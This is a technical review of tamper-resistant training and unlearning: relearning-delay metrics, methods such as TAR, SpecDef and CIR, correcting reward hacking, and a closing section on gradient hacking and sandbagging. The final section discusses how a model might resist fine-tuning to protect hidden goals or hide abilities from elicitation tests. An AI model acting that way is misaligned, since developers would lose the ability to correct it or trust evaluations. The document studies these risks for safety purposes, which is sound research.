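The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that corrective training removed a behavior. If it did, the behavior returns slowly with probability 0.9. If the model retained the behavior, it returns slowly with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, after seeing a slow return,

P(removed | slow) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

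Now suppose the developer also trained the model to relearn slowly, which raises the 0.1 to 0.8. The same observation gives

P(removed | slow) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The same test result raises the tester's estimate only from 50% to 53%. The table also shows what the tester should conclude if the behavior returns quickly.

| | Slow return if removed | Slow return if retained | Chance of removal after a slow return | Chance of removal after a fast return |
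|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective training alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| With training for slow relearning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| The same, with a baseline model that never had the behavior | 0.99 | 0.8 | 55% | 5% |

A fast return of the behavior is still evidence against removal. It is weaker evidence in the middle row than before, because a model that lost the behavior sometimes relearns it quickly, for example when the behavior is easy to learn. A baseline model lets the tester rule out most such cases, as in the bottom row, so a fast return is strong evidence again. The tester still learns little from a slow return, even with a baseline, because resistance training can make a model that kept the behavior look like one that lost it.

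A developer might argue that resistance training also removes some behaviors, so the starting probability should be higher than 50%. If it is 80%, a slow return raises it only to 82%, so the developer's confidence comes almost entirely from whatever justified the 80%.

### A method that maximizes the delay

Khoa Tran and Simon Woo, in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning the explicit aim of unlearning. They train an unlearned model on the forgotten data again and measure how far its error stays above the lowest error it can reach:

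delay = ∫ (error after relearning for time t − lowest error) dt

The relearning score is the sum of the model's error over 100 epochs, or passes through the data. A model whose error falls steadily from 50% to zero over 10 epochs scores about 2.5, and one that takes 100 epochs scores about 25. A long delay is taken as a sign that unlearning removed the data's influence.

For a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, they prove that

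delay ≤ condition number × (starting loss − lowest loss)

where both factors refer to the forgotten data. Neither factor measures what the model knows. In the two-weight example, storing u instead of a raised the condition number from 1 to 10,000 and left the starting loss unchanged. The limit on the delay therefore rises ten-thousandfold although the model has forgotten nothing. And since this is an upper limit, raising it allows a longer delay but does not guarantee one.

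Their method trains on the retained data and also mixes a little random noise into every weight at each step:

new weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × noise

with α at 0.9999 or 0.99999. A variant also takes small steps that raise the loss on the forgotten data. Tran and Woo reason that networks with random weights have high condition numbers, so moving toward random weights should slow relearning.

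The noise step may also remove knowledge, whatever its effect on the condition number. With α at 0.9999, 10,000 steps shrink the original weights to about 37% of their size, not counting what training on the retained data rebuilds. Lee and colleagues' combination of noise and retraining worked similarly.

The results on image classifiers are compatible with removal. In nearly every setting, the model with the longest delay was one Tran and Woo retrained without the forgotten pictures, and their own method also scored high. Other methods' scores show that delay has several causes. SalUn, an earlier unlearning method, produced long delays, but in one setting it also reduced accuracy on the retained pictures to 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model. To avoid rewarding such damage, Tran and Woo compare each model's delay with its ordinary performance.

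On Stable Diffusion, the changes meant to slow relearning made it slightly faster, the opposite of what the method's theory predicts. Adding noise to ESD, an earlier method for erasing concepts, cut the share of test images that a detector classified as nude from 41.3% to 22.4%. But when the models relearned with Adam, the delay score fell from 538 to 524, and adding the loss-raising steps as well lowered it to 517. Adding both to SalUn lowered the score from 530 to 507.

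The experiment is weak evidence of how much the generator had kept, because it included no baseline model that had never seen such images, and because the generator relearned by copying the original generator's predictions.

### Changing the weak directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the text to be forgotten and found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor directions.

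They derive an approximate formula for this pattern:

share of the change reversed after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ is the strength of a direction, meaning the typical size of the activations along it, and c is a constant. The number of steps needed for a given recovery grows as 1/σ². Suppose relearning reverses 90% of the change in a strong direction within 5 steps. In a direction one tenth as strong, the same recovery takes 500 steps, and the first 5 steps reverse only about 2%.

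Minor component unlearning subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Training then mostly changes the minor directions, which relearning restores slowly.

On this formula, the method delays relearning. An attacker who trains long enough gets the change back. Xiao and colleagues add an argument that long training fails too. They reason that minor directions encode details specific to single texts, so the gradients from different texts on the same subject largely cancel. If ρ is the share of the variation that such texts have in common, and B is the number of texts in each batch, the ratio of signal to noise is about

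√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

With ρ at 0.01, a batch of 64 gives a ratio of 0.8, and a batch of 6,400 gives 8. So the argument rules out recovery only if ρ is exactly zero. For any other value, an attacker can recover the change by training on more data.

The method did little by itself but worked much better when combined with CIR, another team's technique that filters dominant directions out of the training gradients. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the base method MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some model layers away from their original direction.

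| | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With minor component unlearning | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With both | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 100 epochs on 80% of the forgotten facts, tested it on the other 20%, and reported its highest smoothed accuracy. Because the model did not see the tested facts during fine-tuning, a rise in accuracy would have been good evidence that it had kept them. The combined method reached 26.4%, which is close to the accuracy of guessing and makes simple suppression unlikely.

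The test does not distinguish removing knowledge from obstructing its relearning, and it had no baseline model that had never seen the material. It was also small, since the biology set has 144 questions and the held-out part only about 29. The gap between 29.7% and 26.4% is therefore about one question. On cybersecurity questions, combining CIR with Fan and colleagues' flattening method, SAM, left accuracy after relearning at 28.5%, lower than the 31.6% with minor component unlearning.

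Xiao and colleagues' explanation of CIR also describes a delay. If λ is the curvature along a changed direction and η is the learning rate, then

change left after T steps = (1 − ηλ)^T × original change

SpecDef makes the loss so steep that training breaks down, while CIR puts the change where the loss is nearly flat, so training barely affects it. CIR's changes are described as ones that relearning "reverses slowly under a limited budget." With ηλ at 0.0001, about 90% of the change is left after 1,000 steps but less than 1% after 50,000.

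They also attacked their own method by training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy on the held-out biology facts rose only to 28.0%, compared with 31.8% for the version with CIR alone. But this attack measures differences by their absolute size, and differences in weak directions are small. An attack that scaled each direction by its usual strength would target the method better.

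A relearning score can guide a method's design without being part of its training loss. Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to subtract partly by accuracy after relearning, which is also their main result. The choice probably did not make their biology result look better, since the setting they reported had the highest accuracy after relearning, and so the least resistance, of the four between 4 and 32 directions. But a developer who tries enough settings and keeps the best one is optimizing for the score, much as if it were in the training loss.

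### Scores that let obstruction pass

To compare models, researchers reduce each relearning run to one number, and the way they do this determines which problems they miss. With a fixed budget of 500 steps, a model that relearns at step 600 gets the same score as one that never relearns. If they test only one learning rate, the result depends on the rate chosen, as it did for TAR. If they measure only the score on hazardous questions, a method can pass by damaging the model's general abilities.

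Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, address the problem of wrecked models. They fine-tune a model on hazardous biology for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each test they compute

S(t) = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general ability

where general ability is the average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under S(t), scaled to the length of the run. Because the two parts are multiplied at each point, a model scores well only if it is both safe and useful at the same time.

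This put TAR's model last of eleven, with a score of 0.145. It scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for general ability. A safety score of 0.917 means that it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

The score still cannot tell a long delay from removal. Suppose a model starts with 30% on WMDP-Bio and general ability of 0.7, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy jumps to 65% when the knowledge returns. The scores would then be:

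| What happens during relearning | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge returns at step 50 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge returns at step 400 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge returns at step 600, after the test ends | 0.49 |
| Knowledge never returns | 0.49 |
| Model breaks down at step 10 (safety 0.9, ability 0.15) | 0.14 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that takes 400 steps to relearn is more resistant than one that takes 50, and the score captures that difference, but both models kept the knowledge.

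A model can also score well because it knows little hazardous biology to begin with, and the score does not distinguish this from slow relearning. The highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with none of the tamper defenses being tested.

All the runs used the same learning rate, 2×10⁻⁵. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested changes to the attack data and the batch size and concluded that the score reflects properties of the model itself. But halving the batch size lowered the score of the undefended Llama-3.1-8B by 0.022, more than the 0.005 by which the best defended model beat it.

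### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to report the worst result over many fine-tuning procedures that the developer did not use in training. The choice of procedures matters more than their number. In the Bayes example, suppose a resistance-trained model that kept the behavior has a 0.8 probability of passing each of three general tests. Passing all three raises the chance of removal from 50% to 59%, even if the tests are independent. If such a model has only a 0.2 probability of passing a test aimed at the obstruction, passing that single test raises the chance of removal from 50% to 82%.

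Casper and colleagues report that little infrastructure exists for testing how models respond to modification, and that it is an open question which modifications to use for worst-case estimates. Most research has covered fine-tuning, although someone with the weights can also edit them directly, prune them or steer the activations. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

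Relearning procedures also stop being held out once a developer learns from them. If the developer revises a defense after each failed test, the tests become part of the defense's training, even if no loss function includes them.

Testers can avoid mistaking collapse for resistance by checking general ability throughout a run, but the checks have to be frequent. SpecDef made models collapse within about ten steps, so a test every 100 steps would not show when or how that happened. A collapsed run should count as inconclusive, because it doesn't show whether the knowledge was still there. Testers can then try a gentler procedure.

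A developer who aims for the longest delay has a reason to go beyond what removal can produce. The aim should instead be to match a model that never had the behavior, so that relearning much more slowly than that model is also a warning sign, as it was for RepNoise. A developer could still tune a model to match this baseline under a known test, so the comparison works best with relearning procedures the developer has not seen.

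If the developer discloses the training objective, a tester can tell whether the 0.1 or the 0.8 in the example applies to slow relearning. The disclosure has to cover both the loss and how the developer chose the method and its settings. It is hard to verify and could help an attacker undo a defense, though the developer could limit it to an outside auditor.

Setting the criteria before an experiment also helps. Epifano decided in advance that replacing cheating demonstrations had to lower the cheating score by more than 21.3 points to count as a clear effect. The reduction fell short by 0.34 points, so Epifano reported the result as unresolved.

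Finally, developers can keep some kinds of test out of training. The tests on weights and activations are useful partly because developers have rarely optimized against them. But these tests can be gamed too. Rupa and Andy trained a small model until their probe stopped working in the usual way. A developer who reserves a good test can't use it to improve the model, and has to resist the temptation to do so each time a model fails.

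### What this means for correcting reward hacking

For reward hacking, a relearning test may be weak evidence even before anyone trains for resistance. Suppose a coding model that never cheated is slow to learn to cheat only half the time, because rewriting tests is easy to learn. Suppose also that a corrected model that kept the tendency is slow 40% of the time, because it rarely tries to cheat and reinforcement learning has little to reward. If the tendency is equally likely to have been removed or kept before the test, a slow result raises the probability of removal only to 56%, and a fast result lowers it only to 45%.

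Training the model to relearn slowly would weaken the test further. The developer might have a good reason to do this, such as keeping the cheating from returning in later training, but could no longer cite slow relearning as evidence that corrective training had removed the tendency.

Epifano's corrective training contained no objective for slow relearning. It reduced reward hacking by replacing demonstrations before the model learned from them, whereas deleting the same demonstrations left the cheating score unchanged. The only already trained model Epifano tried to repair was the one that gave bad medical advice. Ordinary chat data alone reduced its misaligned answers by about half as much as corrections did. Epifano did not test whether either improvement survives further training, and notes other researchers' finding that harmless fine-tuning can hide misalignment while prompts resembling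 the original training data still trigger it.

The resistance methods described here have the opposite gap, because their developers tested them on hazardous knowledge, refusals or images rather than on reward hacking. A direct experiment would take a model that had learned to rewrite tests and correct it in two ways, with and without an objective for slow relearning. Researchers would then fine-tune both versions, and a copy from before the cheating began, on demonstrations of cheating, on honest solutions, and with reinforcement learning. If the resistance-trained version resisted relearning from the demonstrations but cheated again after training on honest solutions, and the earlier copy did not, the resistance would have hidden the tendency to cheat without removing it.

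## What obstruction is good for, and how it blocks later correction

Slow relearning is poor evidence that a behavior is gone, but slowing relearning can still be worth doing. When fine-tuning brings unwanted behavior back, it often does so by accident. For example, a company might fine-tune a chat model on its customer records and unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. If nobody is trying to restore the behavior, delaying its return may be enough.

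### With and without an attacker

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the safety regime, unwanted behavior returns only as a side effect of other training. In the security regime, someone is trying to restore it. They recommend slowing fine-tuning in the safety regime because this makes safeguards harder to lose by accident. They add that it could protect a model from rewards that encourage unsafe behavior, as in reward hacking.

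Slowing relearning helps prevent the behavior from returning by accident, because people with no interest in it stop training when their own task is done. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tests a similar situation. Its method, BECON, adds terms to ordinary safety training that shrink the harmful gradient near the released weights and make the harmful curvature uneven. The test fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly school math problems, with a varying share of harmful ones. With 5% harmful examples, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 10.7% of malicious prompts, and the BECON model to 2.0%. With 25%, the figures were 27.9% and 7.1%. The paper treats the harmful examples as an attack, but a careless user could put together the same mixture.

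BECON did much worse against someone who trained on harmful examples alone. The share of harmful answers was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after twenty and 52.5% after a hundred. An attacker has reason to make a hundred passes over harmful examples, unlike a user training on a math dataset.

In reinforcement learning, a delay can sometimes become lasting protection. Many methods strengthen an attempt in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

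push toward an attempt ∝ its reward − average reward

Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, and that the model rarely cheats. If its honest solutions pass 30% of the time, a successful cheat earns about 0.7 more than the average attempt, and training reinforces it in proportion to that margin. If friction delays cheating until honest solutions pass 95% of the time, the margin is only about 0.05. On tasks that the model can learn to solve, cheating may then never take hold. On tasks that are too hard for it, honest solutions keep failing, so cheating keeps its advantage and friction only postpones it.

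The length of the run matters too. Wu and Tang's models went back to rewriting tests about 25 steps into a 200-step run. Making relearning take ten times as long would have delayed the return to about step 250, after the run had ended.

This argument needs friction that slows cheating but not the task, and SpecDef slows both. A reinforcement learning run on a SpecDef model would probably diverge before the model learned to cheat or to solve anything. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later work could tie the effect to particular kinds of data. None of their experiments involved reward hacking, so their claims about it are predictions.

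They deny that friction gives any security guarantee. They argue that even a defense that forced the attacker to spend heavily would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. An attacker can also get around the obstacle with jailbreak prompts or by training another model on the protected model's outputs.

Zloczower and colleagues go further and conjecture that an adaptive attacker can unlock any harmful capability a released model still contains. In their view, the attacker doesn't need to know how the lock works, only how to search for a nearby model that keeps the original's general ability and shows the suppressed behavior. They infer that lasting protection may require removing the capability, which they consider prohibitively expensive at present.

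The conjecture generalizes from defenses that have no secret component, so anyone who knows the method and has the weights has everything the developer had. A defense that depended on a secret key might be different, and Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at functional encryption and at hardware that verifies what runs on it. The conjecture fits the evidence well for the defenses in this report. It does not weaken the case for friction in the safety regime, because nobody there is searching for a way around the defense.

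A more direct threat to that case is that accidental relearning can happen in many kinds of training run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four hardening methods on image generators and image classifiers. They changed one part of the fine-tuning run at a time, using different examples of the same harmful material or changing settings such as the learning rate, which they raised from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. These changes greatly weakened the protection, and in many cases the hardened model relearned nearly as well as the original. An ordinary user could make either change without knowing the model was protected. Friction therefore needs testing against a range of ordinary training runs, even if no attacker is expected.

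### Four conditions, and what they leave out

Domenic Rosati and others had earlier proposed criteria for a successful defense in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). The paper calls a model immunized if it meets four conditions:

- Resistance: harmful training does not make the model more harmful than a threshold φ that the developer sets. Strong resistance holds for any number of training steps. Weak resistance holds for a limited number, which the developer tries to push beyond what an attacker can afford.
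- Stability: the model does about as well on ordinary tasks as it did before the defense.
- Generalization: the resistance extends to harmful examples that the developer did not use, either from the same domain or from a different one.
- Trainability: the model can still learn harmless tasks, and needs about as many steps as the undefended model. If the two need t₁ and t₂ steps, then |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε for some small ε.

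Resistance concerns only how the model behaves during training, so a model can be resistant whether the developer removed the harmful behavior or obstructed relearning. Friction in the safety regime is a weak form of resistance.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected. But it warns that without trainability, there would be strong pressure to undo the defense for harmless reasons. That pressure could also defeat resistance, because if one user removes the protection to train a customer-service bot and posts the result, everyone else can download the unprotected model.

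None of the four conditions requires that the developer can still correct the model. The trainability condition covers harmless tasks, and Li, Wang and colleagues limit their similar requirement to tasks unrelated to the harmful capability. Correction involves that capability, so to correct a model that cheats, a developer trains it on problems where cheating is possible and shows it honest solutions. These data closely resemble the data the hardening was meant to resist.

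The omission makes sense if the model is already safe before the hardening starts, as the paper assumes, but the paper also says that this is not currently true of language models. The paper covers supervised fine-tuning and leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

### What hardening does to harmless training

Published measurements of trainability are mostly reassuring. The TAR model learned economics normally, and the RepNoise model learned to turn structured data into text about as well as the original. BECON's effects were mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent, first after fine-tuning on a harmless task and then on general tests without fine-tuning.

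| | Not hardened | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| After fine-tuning on news topics | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| After fine-tuning on school math | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 59.0 | 55.3 |

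The result for math depends on the comparison. In another test in the same paper, with no harmful examples in the data, the BECON model again reached 16.0%, compared with 12.2% for a model with ordinary safety training and 16.5% for Booster. Hardening a model against harmful data therefore does not always make harmless learning worse.

These figures measure how well a model did at the end of training, but the trainability condition also concerns how long training took. A model that needed three times as many steps could have the same final accuracy. Such a slowdown is hard to see on easy tasks, which is one reason *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks on which models do poorly without further training.

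SEAM is instead designed to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) reports that this ability fell rapidly as harmful fine-tuning became more intense, and that no attack it tried compromised the model. The attacks varied the number of harmful examples, the learning rate and the optimizer, and included LoRA. Harmless training should be safe because SEAM turns the harmful and harmless gradients in opposite directions, so a small step that improves harmless answers should make harmful ones less likely. But the design doesn't ensure this for legitimate training on material that resembles the harmful data, such as training a model to write examples for a content filter.

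Harmless training can also weaken a defense. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues found that harmless training made neither the original model nor the RepNoise model more harmful, but harmful fine-tuning seemed to work better afterward than before. For the RepNoise model, this effect was small and followed only one of the harmless tasks. They warn, however, that more harmless training might undo the defense. A company that hardens a model once and then updates it every month cannot assume that the protection will last a year.

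### A cheat discovered after the hardening

Suppose a developer finds that a coding model rewrites its tests. The developer corrects this, then hardens the model so that training on cheating demonstrations no longer brings cheating back. A month later, a customer reports that the model sometimes recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. The developer had checked only for changes to the test file.

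Whether the developer can now train out the newly found cheat depends on whether the hardening covers it. If it doesn't, corrective training should work normally, but the model was never protected against learning that cheat. If it does, the hardening may slow the correction too, even though this kind of generalization is one of the four conditions for a good defense.

How much obstruction slows a later correction depends on the method. Fan and colleagues' flattening shrinks the gradient equally in both directions, so if the developer corrects the model by lowering the probability of cheating answers, the flat region slows the correction as much as it slows relearning. Training on honest solutions uses a different loss, and its gradient may be larger. Huang and colleagues' gate blocks gradients according to a token's activations, so it may block a correction when the problem and much of the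 code are the same as in a cheating example. With SpecDef, every correction diverges until the developer removes the alteration. SEAM should interfere less with correction because it blocks mainly one direction. Near the released weights, a step away from harmful answers should improve ordinary ones.

The same reasoning applies to any hardening method. Its value for later training depends on the ratio

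selectivity = slowdown of unwanted training ÷ slowdown of wanted training

For SpecDef this is about 1. For a method aimed at harmful data, it may be large when the wanted training is on economics or news. It is probably smallest when the wanted training corrects the same kind of behavior, because the two sets of data are then most alike. Nobody seems to have measured it for corrections, but a developer could by hardening a model that still has a known flaw and counting the steps needed to correct the flaw.

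The developer has four ways out:

| Option | What the developer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the weights saved before hardening | A saved copy, and time to correct, test and harden it again | Any training done since then is lost |
| Undo the hardening | A record of the method and its settings | Test-rewriting may come back with it |
| Distill into a new model | Compute, a large set of prompts, and a filter that catches both cheats | The new model copies any cheating the filter misses |
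| Retrain from the start | The original data, a repaired reward and the full training budget | The repaired reward may have another flaw |

Returning to saved weights is usually the best choice, and the only preparation it requires is storing one more copy. Hardening again takes little compute compared with training the model. If the developer has trained the model further since the hardening, they also have to repeat that training on the corrected copy.

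A developer can undo SpecDef just by merging the inserted layers. TAR and RepNoise change the weights through long training, so they have no simple inverse. To undo them, the developer would have to look for a fine-tuning procedure that the hardening doesn't block, as an attacker would. It helps to know the method's weaknesses and which attacks the training simulated. If Zloczower and colleagues are right, some procedure always works. But the hardening may have been all that kept the first cheat, test-rewriting, from returning, so the developer has to check for it again and may have to correct it a second time.

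Distillation gets rid of the old weights and any obstacle in them if the new model starts from random or heavily damaged weights. But the new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it also learns to return memorized test answers unless the developer filters those answers out. The filter is easier to build after the customer's report, because the developer then knows what to look for.

Retraining from the start costs the most and is worthwhile mainly when the flaw lies in something that shaped the whole model. It also gives the developer a baseline for relearning tests, as long as the new model never learns to cheat.

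If the developer has already published the weights, these options fix only future releases. Existing copies keep the cheat, and their users are less able to remove it than the developer because they have neither the earlier weights nor a record of the hardening.

### Test models that keep misbehaving

Experiments on test models, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, suggest that even thorough correction before hardening may leave problems to be found later.

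In one series of experiments, researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B fifteen unusual behaviors, such as mentioning cats or answering in Spanish, which appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. They then trained the model on unrelated prompts without the trigger, with pirate-style answers written by another model. When they had instilled the behaviors by training all the weights, the pirate-style training reduced the rate of misbehavior by only about a quarter, on average, before the model's math score had dropped by a tenth.

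Other test models lost their behavior quickly. Behaviors instilled with LoRA were much less durable than those instilled by training all the weights, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA matrices grew. Behaviors that came only from a fixed instruction in the prompt disappeared with little loss of ability. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.3-70B was trained with LoRA to follow hidden instructions in a user's message. It followed them 82% of the time, but only about 8% of the time after further training on 500 ordinary chat examples.

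The learning rate and the data also changed the results. In tests on two behaviors, larger models mostly kept the behavior better than smaller ones at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, but model size made no difference at 5×10⁻⁵. Training on pirate-style answers removed misbehavior much better than training on ordinary answers did. A claim that a behavior "survives correction" therefore needs the same details as a claim of relearning resistance, including the data, the learning rate and how much general ability the model lost.

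None of these models had been hardened. The corrective training probably barely affected the behaviors that lasted, because its data never included the trigger. Similarly, if a developer corrects cheating only on problems that the tests cover, the model's behavior on other problems may not change. Hardening the model at that point can make that behavior more difficult to train out later.

The fragile test models create the opposite danger. If almost any further training removes a behavior from a test model, a corrective method may succeed there and still fail on a behavior that arose over a long reinforcement learning run. A developer who relies on that method could harden the model too early.

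### Correct, test, then harden

It therefore makes sense to correct the model, test it, and harden it last. Before hardening, relearning tests and weight comparisons are still informative, and ordinary training can still correct any flaws found.

The tests should cover more than the behavior that prompted the correction. In the example, the developer needed coding problems with several ways to cheat, including some that the corrective data left out. The developer should also run the fine-tuning test on honest solutions while training still works normally.

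Saving the unhardened weights makes a mistake in this order much easier to fix. The copy needs strict access controls because it lacks the released model's protection. The developer should also keep the hardening data, settings and random seeds, which help to undo the hardening and to tell an outside auditor what the model resists.

Using friction against reward hacking in later reinforcement learning complicates the order of correction and hardening, because the developer has to harden the model before a training run that may create new flaws. The developer can first correct and test the model, save a copy, and then harden the model only against the kinds of cheating already found. During the run, the developer can check often for cheating of any kind. If a new kind appears, the developer can stop, go back to the saved copy, repair the reward, correct the model if needed, and start again.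 Correcting the hardened model in the middle of the run would mean working against the friction the developer had added.

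## What engineered resistance says about gradient hacking

In all the experiments so far, people made the model resist fine-tuning. A sufficiently capable model might have its own reasons to resist, for example if further training would change its goals or expose an ability that would stop its developer from releasing it. Researchers have no convincing evidence that any model has resisted for such reasons, so some have used the results of these experiments to estimate how hard it would be.

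### Two ways a model could interfere with its training

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the one the developer intended, and the model may behave well in training only to protect it. In a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) suggested that such a model could also influence its own gradient, for example by "making itself more brittle in the case where its objective gets changed".

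Evan Hubinger expanded the footnote into a post, *Gradient hacking* (2019). He imagined a developer who has the resources to inspect a model's internal reasoning only once, after training. A deceptive model with this information could steer training toward a version of itself that behaves the same way but lacks the reasoning an inspection would catch. Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the model throughout training.

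People often describe a gradient hacker as reshaping the loss. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) objects that in supervised training, the data and the loss function determine the loss for every possible setting of the weights before training starts, and the model's weights only pick out one point. It concludes that any gradient hacker must be one of three kinds:

- A convergent gradient hacker sits at a minimum of the loss that also happens to serve the model's own objective.
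- A nonconvergent gradient hacker keeps training from reaching a minimum, for example by exploiting rounding errors or a region where progress is extremely slow.
- A nonstationary gradient hacker changes the loss itself. This is possible in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become its training data.

The obstruction that developers create most resembles the nonconvergent kind, since it keeps ordinary training from getting anywhere useful.

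When a model interferes with training by limiting what it tries, researchers now usually treat this as a separate problem, called exploration hacking. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes an AI that deliberately gives very low probability to actions that would score well, so training never samples or reinforces them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain that an exploration hacker manipulates the training data, while a gradient hacker manipulates how gradient descent updates the model. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies the data, so a model cannot protect itself by limiting what it tries.

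### Why a tripwire does not stop gradient descent

Hubinger's example of gradient hacking is a model that checks whether its objective still meets some criterion and fails badly if it doesn't. He argued that gradient descent would then leave the objective unchanged, even if the failure was never triggered, because changing the objective while everything else stayed fixed would raise the loss.

*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) points out that a penalty with a sharp threshold doesn't affect the gradient until the threshold is crossed. Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and the loss is ½(w − 1)², so training pushes w toward 1. The model adds a penalty of 5g² whenever w exceeds 0.5, where g sets the penalty's strength and starts at 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, w crosses 0.5 on the seventh step, and the penalty adds 5 to the loss. But g now has a gradient of 10, so the eighth step reduces it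 from 1 to 0. This removes the penalty, and w continues toward 1.

In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture gave a general argument that, in supervised training on fixed data, idealized gradient descent would probably not let a gradient hacker form or last. Gradient descent updates every weight at once, including those that carry out the hack, according to each weight's own effect on the loss. Each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current point, so a model cannot protect the hack by making up for a higher loss now with a lower one later, or by making the loss rise sharply at nearby points.

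Real training differs from the ideal in ways that a gradient hacker might exploit. Developers cap the size of gradients, which could protect very large weights, and they average gradients over batches, where effects on different examples could cancel out. Some architectures have parts that pass no gradient. Training can also be very slow where the curvature is bad, and Conjecture's post suggests that a gradient hacker could survive there for an entire training run. Conjecture expects better optimizers to close this loophole, and expects developers to be able to see most of the others without understanding the model's internals.

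The experiments on engineered resistance only partly support this. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, optimizers that estimate curvature easily undid earlier defenses, but not SpecDef when its factor was large enough.

Conjecture's post also claims that a gradient hacker cannot shield any part of itself that has a differentiable connection to the rest of the network. The path closed by two zero weights in the earlier example is a counterexample, because neither weight gets a gradient even though the path is differentiable. But anything behind a closed path has no effect on the model's outputs, so a hidden objective could survive there but not influence what the model does. A path that opens only for certain inputs would be more useful to a deceptive model.

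Attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand have also failed. Conjecture's post describes trying for some time to construct small examples. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long online discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These failures are weak evidence against gradient hacking, because people can't write the weights of a capable language model by hand either. Resistance training, by contrast, uses optimization to look for resistant weights.

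### The argument from tamper resistance

The LessWrong post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) bases an argument on this. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and elicitation means bringing out abilities a model has but may not show. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is dangerously capable and suspects it might sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. The developer fine-tunes it on questions with correct answers, then tests it on new questions of the same kind. If the score stays low, the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability and releases it.

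A model that wanted to be released would have to defeat this test. The argument that a current model would find this hard has five premises:

1. To defeat the test, the model needs weights at which fine-tuning does not bring out an ability it has.
2. Developers who train for tamper resistance are looking for weights of a similar kind.
3. Developers can do everything the model can and more. The model can act only through its outputs and activations, while developers can also change the weights, the data and the optimizer.
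4. The model is about as intelligent as a person, not far more so.
5. Developers have not succeeded. TAR, the method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, produces resistance that several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo.

Developers have greater means to search for resistant weights than the model does, so if their search fails, the model's should too. This argument holds even if resistant weights exist, as long as a search as direct as TAR's does not find them.

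The post cautions that mesa-optimizers might form early in training, while developers usually add resistance at the end, and that methods for tamper resistance may improve. It also says that filtering the training data gives more lasting resistance, but that leaving out data does not seem like a way to create a mesa-optimizer. Its conclusion covers only supervised fine-tuning, and developers use many other kinds of training.

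The second premise is less secure than the post suggests, because some differences between the two tasks make sandbagging easier than tamper resistance and others make it harder. A sandbagging model has to withstand only the procedure its developer uses, which is much easier than withstanding every procedure an attacker might choose, as a tamper-resistant model must. TAR's model, for example, would have fooled a developer who fine-tuned it only at the lowest learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' re-test. *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) notes that knowing the step size or the order of the data could help a model interfere with its training.

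A tamper-resistant model can pass a test of resistance to relearning by losing the ability altogether or by becoming bad at everything. But a model that sandbags so that it can use the ability later must keep it working and look normal. Developers who train for resistance often fail to preserve even ordinary abilities.

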